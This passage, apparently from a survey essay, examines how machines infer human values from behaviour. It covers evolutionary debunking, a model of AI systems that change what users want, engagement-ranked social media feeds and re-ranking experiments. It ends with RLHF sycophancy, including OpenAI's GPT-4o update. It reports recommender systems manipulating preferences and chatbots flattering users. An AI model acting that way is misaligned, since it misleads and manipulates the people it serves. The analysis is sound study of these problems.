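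Nguyen judges a value by whether people keep adjusting it to suit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them gracefully, and came home happy. Someone captured by the scale would have ignored the misery. To apply this standard, a machine could check whether the reporter's idea of a good story still changes with experience, for example when a popular story leaves her feeling she has wasted a week.

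But the fox also adjusts to his circumstances. He feels better once he stops wanting the grapes, and Vasanti may suffer less if she stops expecting a gentle husband. Nguyen's climber and Elster's fox both change what they want because their old goals were making them unhappy. An observer who approves of one change but not the other needs a view about which circumstances people ought to adapt to and which they ought to be able to change.

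The origin of a value can still be relevant. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still happen to be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

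If the reporter believes that alarming headlines make readers better informed, and the bonus would have led her to believe this whether or not it was true, she should check, perhaps by testing what readers remember. No similar test can show whether a big audience is worth wanting for its own sake, unless values can be true or false in the way that factual beliefs can.

### Natural selection as the pressure

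Natural selection has shaped what everyone wants, although nobody designed it as an incentive scheme. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without knowing anything about poison. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for mechanisms like this aversion to bitterness, because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a harmful action before it kills the animal. If human values developed like this, they began as proxies for survival and reproduction.

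Evolutionary debunking arguments use this history as a reason to doubt our values. Dale and Saad explain that the arguments combine two claims, that natural selection shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth. If both are true, evolution is like the pill. Some philosophers apply the argument only to certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think it undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone, while François Jaquet uses it against favouring our own species. Others, including Joyce and Sharon Street, apply it to moral values in general.

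Dale and Saad examine what this would mean for aligning AI with human values. On the most ambitious version of the argument, our values are deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them, so nobody could say what a machine should aim for. Telling the machine to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because choosing that criterion is itself a value judgement, and the argument applies to it too.

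They do not endorse this version, and they note that all such arguments are extremely controversial. People may be entitled to reject an argument that would overturn so much of what they believe. Selective arguments are more plausible, and a machine could still rely on the values that survive them. The argument is also much weaker if moral facts depend on human attitudes, just as nobody tries to debunk etiquette by pointing out that it would have been different if people had been different. Dale and Saad suggest a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what a system does.

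*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum proposal, uses the same history to seek a scientific definition of human values. Its author thinks evolutionary psychology can explain both what people value and why. The theory would also identify when people are mistaken, for example when they eat so much sugar that they develop fatal diabetes. Such mistakes are most likely in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. The theory would not rank every possible outcome, because evolved moral intuitions clearly favour fairness and oppose killing everyone but give little guidance on many other questions.

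Both approaches accept that evolution produced tendencies such as putting humans first, but the debunker treats evolution as a source of error, while the forum author uses it as the standard for detecting errors. A debunker may conclude that the tendency to put humans first is no evidence of who matters, and Dale and Saad point out that this could leave people unsure how the moral standing of humans compares with that of AI systems. The forum author considers it a category error to extend moral concern to a machine that people built, because that concern evolved for dealings with other evolved beings.

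The proposal's author says that it describes human intuitions and makes no claim about what is really right. That may be true of the description, but deciding to have machines act on evolved motives, and to treat maladaptive behaviour as a mistake, is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children are not making a mistake by their own standards, even if their choice is maladaptive. The reporter's pleasure in a large audience is also hard to classify. It may come from an evolved wish for status, which would make it a human value, or the hourly traffic figures may exploit that wish as sugar exploits a taste for ripe fruit.

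### When the machine itself changes what people want

Employers, families, rankings and evolution shape what people want, and a machine that serves someone for years will too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can move the person from one state to another.

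In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. When he is normal, Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. In either state, he applies his current scores to all steps, including those when he is in the other state.

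To compare two policies, somebody has to decide which Bob does the scoring. Over ten steps, starting with Bob in his normal state, the totals are:

| Whose judgement counts | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If earlier wants count, the system should leave Bob alone. If current wants count at each step, it should convert him, because he loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at each of the nine remaining steps. If later wants count, it should also convert him, and his initial objection is left out of the total. In all three cases the system knows everything about Bob's preferences, so more data would not settle which wants should count.

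The middle row depends on adding the normal Bob's scores to the converted Bob's as though both used the same scale. If the normal Bob had given the first conspiracy theory −10,000, the system would have left him alone. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural point where this would stop.

Planning less far ahead protects Bob in this case, because over two steps conversion earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. For a class of simple settings in which such a change is permanent, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that adds up current scores will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead, if the person's average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be before. A short horizon can also do harm. Clickbait pleases readers at once but makes them trust the site less later, so a system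 that considers only the next click will choose it.

Judging by a person's earlier wants doesn't always leave him as he was, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and rate every step −10. If his original wants are the standard, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

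Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of a system's alignment with a person whose values change. Each notion either fails in at least one of their examples or avoids failure by having the system do very little.

| What the system aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| High scores by the person's wants at each moment | It converts Bob, because the new Bob is easier to please |
| High scores by the person's final wants | It can convert Bob even if it acts only once, since his earlier objections count for nothing |
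| High scores by the person's initial wants | It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| High scores by the wants the person would have had without the system | It cannot help people improve on those wants, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| High scores by current wants, as long as these develop as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, the best it can do is nothing |
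| The highest score at the next step only | It chooses clickbait, and is less capable in general |
| High scores by one privileged set of wants | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| A result at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of wants the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The rule about final wants gives an odd result in Derek's case. The best policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns before he judges the whole period, so he approves of it.

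Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table themselves. It permits a system to change someone if every version of that person would be at least as well off by that version's own standards. A tutor might meet this condition with a willing student. Showing Bob any conspiracy theory makes things worse by his normal standards, so the system can never do it. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he therefore goes back to normal, although he doesn't want to be left alone at the time.

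Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who lies tired on the sofa scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Many people would let the earlier, normal Bob decide in his case but the later Diana decide in hers. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, because Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's.

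One reply is that the model leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues accept that it might, but doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact in practice. They also acknowledge that their reward functions score actions and cannot directly represent approval or disapproval of a change in what someone wants. Christman's test concerns that approval, but it does not easily separate Bob's case from Diana's, because both would have resisted the change at the start and both approve of it afterwards. The difference may be that conspiracy theories make it harder for Bob to think about what has happened to him, while exercise has no such effect on Diana. Drawing that distinction requires a judgement about what good thinking involves, which a conspiracy theorist would dispute.

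The same choice arises for the reporter, between her younger self, who disliked alarming headlines, and her experienced self, who is proud of her audience. A machine that helps her write will influence which of them she becomes. It could try to leave her wants as they would have been without it, but that requires defining what doing nothing means. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the neutral option and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary. A system that chooses what people read has to show them something, and whatever it shows can change what they want to read next.

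## Social media feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies run the largest systems that infer what people want from what they do. Their ranking algorithms choose posts for billions of people every day, mostly by predicting which ones each person will engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such an algorithm treats attention as a revealed preference. If a reader stops scrolling at "Is your water poisoning your children?", it will show her more headlines like it.

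Many users seem to regret the time they spend on social media feeds. One explanation is that platforms sell more advertising when visits are longer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform run purely for its users' benefit could build a feed they regret using.

### Two selves and one visit

They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely guessed that the guest wanted more.

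Kleinberg and colleagues model a user scrolling a feed as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, the feed's "moreishness", and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next post. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until it loses interest, and after each post it stays interested with probability q, the feed's "span". With each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

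A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it won't if the net benefit would be negative. With v at 3 and W at 1, some possible feeds look like this:

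| Feed | Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Posts per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still to put down | 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Even harder to put down | 12/13 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Suppose a platform tests two changes to the original feed. One makes the feed interesting for longer, and the other makes it harder to leave. Both double the average visit from 5 posts to 10. The first change doubles the user's benefit and the second halves it, but the platform measures only the length of visits, so the changes look equally good.

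If a platform keeps making its feed harder to put down, visits get longer until the user gains nothing from them on balance, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only this quality, moreishness, varies, visits are always longest when the user's net benefit is zero. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

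Moreishness isn't always bad, because a post that is hard to put down may also be a better post. Suppose v = 3 + p and q stays at 0.8. The net benefit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as visits lengthen from 5 posts to just over 6, then falls to zero at about 20 posts. A platform that optimized for engagement would help users at first, but would then lengthen visits well past the point of greatest benefit. Engagement can also be a misleading measure for users with no impulsive self, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

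The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to maximise the user's net benefit. It still picks the feed with the longest visits, because visits are all it can observe and it assumes that people stay for as long as they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank posts based on the user's activity would make the same mistake. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to correct the platform's inferences. The motive may still matter in practice, since a company that profits from long visits has little reason to look for better evidence.

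Their conclusion depends on the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, and that the impulsive self's pleasure adds nothing to the net benefit. A nurse who scrolls through silly videos for an hour after a night shift may be getting something she needs, even if she tells herself she should have been reading. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows an interpretation in which she wants to scroll and is mistaken to disapprove of it.

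Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use occasional surveys to find out when to trust engagement. A platform could ask some users after each visit how happy they were with the time they spent, then compare their answers with the length of the visit. As visits get longer, reported benefit will eventually fall if the feed is more moreish than interesting (p above q), and eventually rise if q is above p. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few thousand answers might be enough to show which kind of feed they have.

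### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues ran this kind of check from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

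The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets typically vary). People choose whom to follow, but a taste for following angry people can't fully explain this difference. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

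When asked which tweets they wanted, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement algorithm than without it. People's clicks and answers therefore roughly agreed for tweets in general but conflicted for political tweets.

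This is much weaker than the claim that feeds show people things they don't want, but it does suggest that an algorithm trained on engagement can be badly wrong about what people want on one subject while doing fairly well on average. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they had to consider each tweet instead of scrolling past it. The algorithm had probably also influenced whom they followed over the years, which would make the two sets of tweets more alike.

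### Ideals, plans and time limits

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommending content based on what people wish they wanted. They asked 898 people to rate news articles on how much they actually wanted to read them and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings from a person's responses to other articles. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

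In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to 42 posts and received one recommendation each. The main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. Most answers were on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
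|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service that aimed at their ideals. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that both users and companies could gain from such a service, but acknowledge that neither kind of recommendation is better in every respect. People rated their enjoyment half a point higher for the articles that matched their actual wants. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula would leave out that enjoyment if only the impulsive self felt it, but people reported it while calmly answering a survey, so it may not have been purely impulsive.

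The word "ideally" may also lead people to describe someone more admirable than themselves. A reader who says she would ideally read about pensions may then say that an article about pensions left her better off, because a sensible person would say so. The questions about payment and future use are only a partial check on this, because they also rely on self-reports. Reactions to one article also may not carry over to a whole feed, and a person who likes the idea of a worthier feed might abandon it within a week.

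Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, relied more on what people did to restrain themselves than on what they said. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot.

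Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. The group used the six apps for 22 minutes less each day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict their future options unless they expect to choose badly.

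A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. A feed therefore helps produce the wants it measures, much as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example does with Bob.

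Each lapse of self-control strengthens the habit and so increases later use, which makes the total effect larger than the 22 minutes that the limits saved. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model that included both habit and self-control problems, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys had encouraged them to set limits that matched their own ideals. Adjusting the sample to look more like the US population raised the estimate.

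If the figure is about right, people with complete self-control would still spend more than two-thirds as much time on social media. An algorithm that treated all scrolling as a lapse of self-control would therefore be wrong more often than one that treated none of it that way. But the algorithm would still have to identify which third to discount, and planned and unplanned scrolling look the same in the data.

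The figure also takes people's plans as the standard. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the time of the decision as an ancillary condition and ask why yesterday's choice should overrule today's. One possible answer is that people felt better when they kept to their plans. Both treatments reduced reported symptoms of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. The people who received payments also scored higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change measurably.

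The payments complicate the idea of finding people's values by subtracting incentives, because they were an incentive that moved many people towards the amount of use they said they wanted. When Allcott and colleagues offered participants a choice between the payment scheme and a fixed sum, 24% said they valued the scheme more highly because they wanted a reason to cut down.

### Users who would like everyone to leave

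A person with perfect self-control might still use a platform that she wishes did not exist. Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by how much money she would want in exchange for giving it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. Suppose a student would want $40 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stayed. She might also pay $15 to have the whole campus leave, herself included. These answers are consistent because the main benefit she gets from Instagram is not being the only one who isn't on it.

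Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this pattern among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Their experiments used real stakes to discourage exaggeration. By the usual measure, both platforms made students better off, but both made them worse off once the economists counted the harm to non-users, such as being left out. Large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it not exist.

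No amount of click data would reveal this. The student opens Instagram many times a day, and on reflection she agrees that she should, because her friends are there, so she is not making an error that an economist could correct. Her behaviour accurately shows what she prefers while everyone else stays, but everyone has never left at once, so a machine has no record of what she would choose if they did. An incentive that other people create by being present is as constant as the reporter's bonus and just as hard to detect.

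The finding offers a way to test a well-known claim about competition. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes situations he calls multipolar traps. When people or companies compete for some goal, anyone who sacrifices another value for that goal pulls ahead, and the rest must do the same or lose. In the end, everyone has given up the value and nobody is any further ahead. In the strongest form of the claim, such competition produces outcomes that nobody wants.

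The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study fit part of this description. Many of them would gladly end their situation, but none can end it by leaving. Still, "nobody" is too strong, since the other students did not prefer a world without the platform, and the companies' shareholders presumably like things as they are. The students' trap also differs from most of Alexander's, in which people give up something they value to beat one another. The students stay because a network is more useful when other people are on it, and this could trap them even if there were only one platform and no competition.

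Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that things look much better if they are only 95% selfish. This may be true of many markets, but a little kindness would not help the students much. Someone who left Instagram for the sake of people who aren't on it would be left out themselves and would help those people only very slightly. An agreement to leave together would work, and Alexander also lists coordination among the things that limit such traps.

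The students answered for themselves, at one time of life, about only two platforms. They may also have imagined a world without TikTok differently from one another. Some may have pictured more evenings with friends, when they would in fact have switched to another app.

### What people's answers get wrong

Since clicks can mislead in all these ways, an obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's.

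It did this mostly by showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents. They saw less hostility towards their own party, but about as much towards the opposing party as before. So part of what people said they wanted was to hear less from people they disagree with. They may want this even on reflection. Earlier research on Facebook defined groups by race or religion, and found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias towards people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be more deliberate than favouring one's own race.

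The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. The improvement came from the researchers' judgement, not the users', much as Goodin would have officials disregard malevolent preferences. The pool was also small, with only twenty tweets, about half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

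People also can't always say what they like or why. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) cites decades of psychological research in which people knew that they preferred one thing to another but not how they had reached that preference. It recommends adding people's answers to the behavioural data and warns against replacing one with the other. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a system interviewed people about the feed they wanted. Participants often worked out their preferences during the interview, by adopting, editing or rejecting the options it offered. They also answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the system could then give those answers too much weight when building the feed.

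Answers that make a person look good are harder to detect. In *Alexandria* (2025), users of a browser extension could choose which values to raise or lower in their feeds. The values they often raised included knowledge (72.3%), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%). These users may well want more wisdom in their feeds, but someone trying to impress a researcher would have picked the same values, and the choices alone can't show how many people did that.

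There are also very few answers to learn from. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a video recommender on viewers' answers about how satisfied they were with the video they had just seen, which were extremely rare compared with other data. The answers agreed closely with how viewers behaved afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the answers were reliable. But judging answers by whether they match behaviour would make the ones a platform most needs, from people who watched something they wished they hadn't, seem the least reliable.

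*CTRL-Rec* (2025) works around the shortage by using a language model. The user types a request, such as "posts that are witty but not mean", and the language model predicts how the user would judge each post given that request. The recommender then combines these predictions with its usual engagement predictions. Somebody still has to decide how much the request should count if the user keeps clicking on mean posts.

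### Re-ranked feeds in use

Several recent experiments have changed real people's feeds according to values stated in advance. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes achievement, caring and pleasure. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the algorithm raised or lowered posts according to the weight the user gave each value.

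In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell a feed based on their values from Twitter's usual one, though less easily when they had adjusted many values at once. The two feeds put posts in almost unrelated orders, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order. This shows that a feed can reflect people's instructions in a way they recognise, but they may recognise it without benefiting from it or returning to it.

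*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) followed people for longer. Its browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts users to think about what they want while they scroll. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest adding a preference to avoid them. It then removes and inserts videos, and generates fake viewing activity on the user's behalf so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of what they asked for.

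Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used the full system, and the others used a version in which they had to start any changes themselves. With the full system, 49.3% of the videos in people's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. They spent 58.7% of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21.0%. They revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where some people forgot the tool was there.

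Both groups found their version about equally easy to use, so the prompts don't seem to have made scrolling worse. Fifteen people are too few to establish much more. A system that suggests preferences may also help create them, as the interviews about feeds did. For example, someone who has just disliked a video game clip may agree to avoid all such clips and regret it the next evening.

The largest of these experiments is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the final sample to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also ranked insults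 and outrage lower. The others added news from reliable sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The researchers and a panel of judges chose these aims, so the feeds followed the experts' values, not necessarily the users'.

On average, the altered feeds slightly reduced hostility between the parties. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it grows in two and a half years under the long-term trend in the United States. In an earlier experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down Twitter users' feeds for ten days, and hostility fell by 2.1 points.

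It is less clear that people were better off. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from two feeds, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued. The feed that moved outrage down and constructive posts up was closest to what Milli and colleagues' participants had asked for. It reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations and did not significantly lower people's ratings of their experience.

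People kept using the altered feeds, and were no more likely to drop out of the study than people without them. Their daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X is evidence against the strongest reading of Alexander's essay, that competition has already forced platforms to sacrifice everything else for attention. If that were true, a feed that researchers had designed to calm people down should not have held their attention for longer. People did spend less time on Facebook, as Alexander would expect. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The experiment also could not show how politicians and journalists would write if every feed rewarded calmer posts.

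Changing a feed also changes the data its algorithm learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform that wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, viewers who received these reminders increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% in the week of the campaign, and the increase lasted for weeks after it ended. By contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that breaks in a moreish feed could reduce the time people spend on it.

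Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had shown some people too little celebrity content to find out that they would watch it. The reminders were celebrity videos, and when people responded to them, the algorithm recommended more. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting a mistaken estimate of what users prefer. They may be right, but the evidence is that people watched more, which would also happen if the feed had simply become harder to stop watching. If a viewer meant to be asleep by one but watched celebrity videos until three, the platform would treat the extra viewing as a sign that it now understood their preferences better.

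## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot companies collect users' ratings of what they have just read, which social media feeds mostly lack. ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who take part in RLHF choose between pairs of answers. A rating seems better evidence of what someone values than a click on a headline, but people enjoy hearing that they are right, and they usually rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good. Training on their ratings can therefore make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they like to hear even when that is inaccurate or against their interests.

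Suppose the reporter asks a chatbot whether "Is your water poisoning your children?" is a fair headline for a story about three failed taps out of forty. The chatbot calls the headline brave and gripping, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She may have valued the advice, enjoyed the praise, or been too busy to notice that the answer never mentioned the other 37 taps.

### What a rating mixes together

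Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts these possibilities into one formula. When a rater compares two answers,

log odds of choosing answer 1 = default + attention × (value of answer 1 − value of answer 2).

Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log odds of 0.4 a chance of about 60%. An answer's value is how good the rater would think it if she considered everything relevant and applied the standard the developer intends. Attention measures how strongly the difference in value affects her choice. The default covers anything else that affects it, such as which answer comes first or has the more familiar format. The comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues is the special case in which the default is always 0 and attention is always 1.

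If 60% of raters choose answer 1, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Difference in value | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 is slightly better, and raters notice | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 1 is much better, but raters hardly notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but raters like the format of answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Answer 1 is much worse, but raters hardly notice and like its format | −4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

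More votes would only make the 60% more precise. Xing proves that for any proposed values, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. A machine therefore can't recover values from votes without assuming something about attention and defaults, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's machine can't recover a reward function without assuming something about the planner.

When raters are a tenth as attentive, the machine needs roughly a hundred times as many votes to determine which of two answers is better, even if their level of attention is known. This is a particular problem for the answers developers most need people to judge well. Raters can easily see that an answer is garbled, but they may split evenly between an accurate answer and a fluent one that is subtly misleading, and the standard formula would then score the two as equally good.

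### How correct votes can produce a wrong ranking

Inattention can do more than blur a ranking. Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so raters quickly see which is better. A has a different layout, and comparing it with either of the others takes closer reading than most raters give it. With attention levels from Xing's example, 100 votes on each pair would come out like this:

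| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Votes | Votes the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 to 40 | 47 to 53 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 to 40 | 73 to 27 |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88 to 12 | 75 to 25 |

A, the better answer, wins a majority of votes against both B and C. But the standard formula, fitted to these votes, gives C a score of 0, A about 0.99 and B about 1.10, so it ranks B first. This happens because the fitted scores have to reproduce each answer's total number of wins, and B beats C so heavily that it has 128 wins to A's 120. A chatbot that learned from these scores would favour B, although most raters who compared it with A preferred A.

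The problem can be detected in the votes. If they came from a single score for each answer, A's lead over C in log odds would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Those leads are 0.4 and 2, which add up to 2.4, but A leads C by only 0.4, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

Xing looked for mismatches like this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of the overall pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced mismatches. Chance alone would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time.

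This is evidence against the single score, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people were inattentive. The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of question, and differences in taste can produce such mismatches even if everyone reads carefully. Xing doesn't claim to have found the cause. The excess was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer probably takes more effort.

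The same test would miss a constant bias toward flattery. Suppose raters add 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises them. They would then prefer a flattering answer worth 1 to a frank one worth 1.3, by 55% to 45%. The log odds would still add up along every chain, so the formula would fit perfectly and count the praise as part of the flattering answer's value.

Raters' beliefs about a model's abilities also affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could send a less capable car over the edge. In an experiment, changing what participants believed about a system's abilities changed how they rated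 it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that users' approval can be misleading when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

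This could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by half a point.

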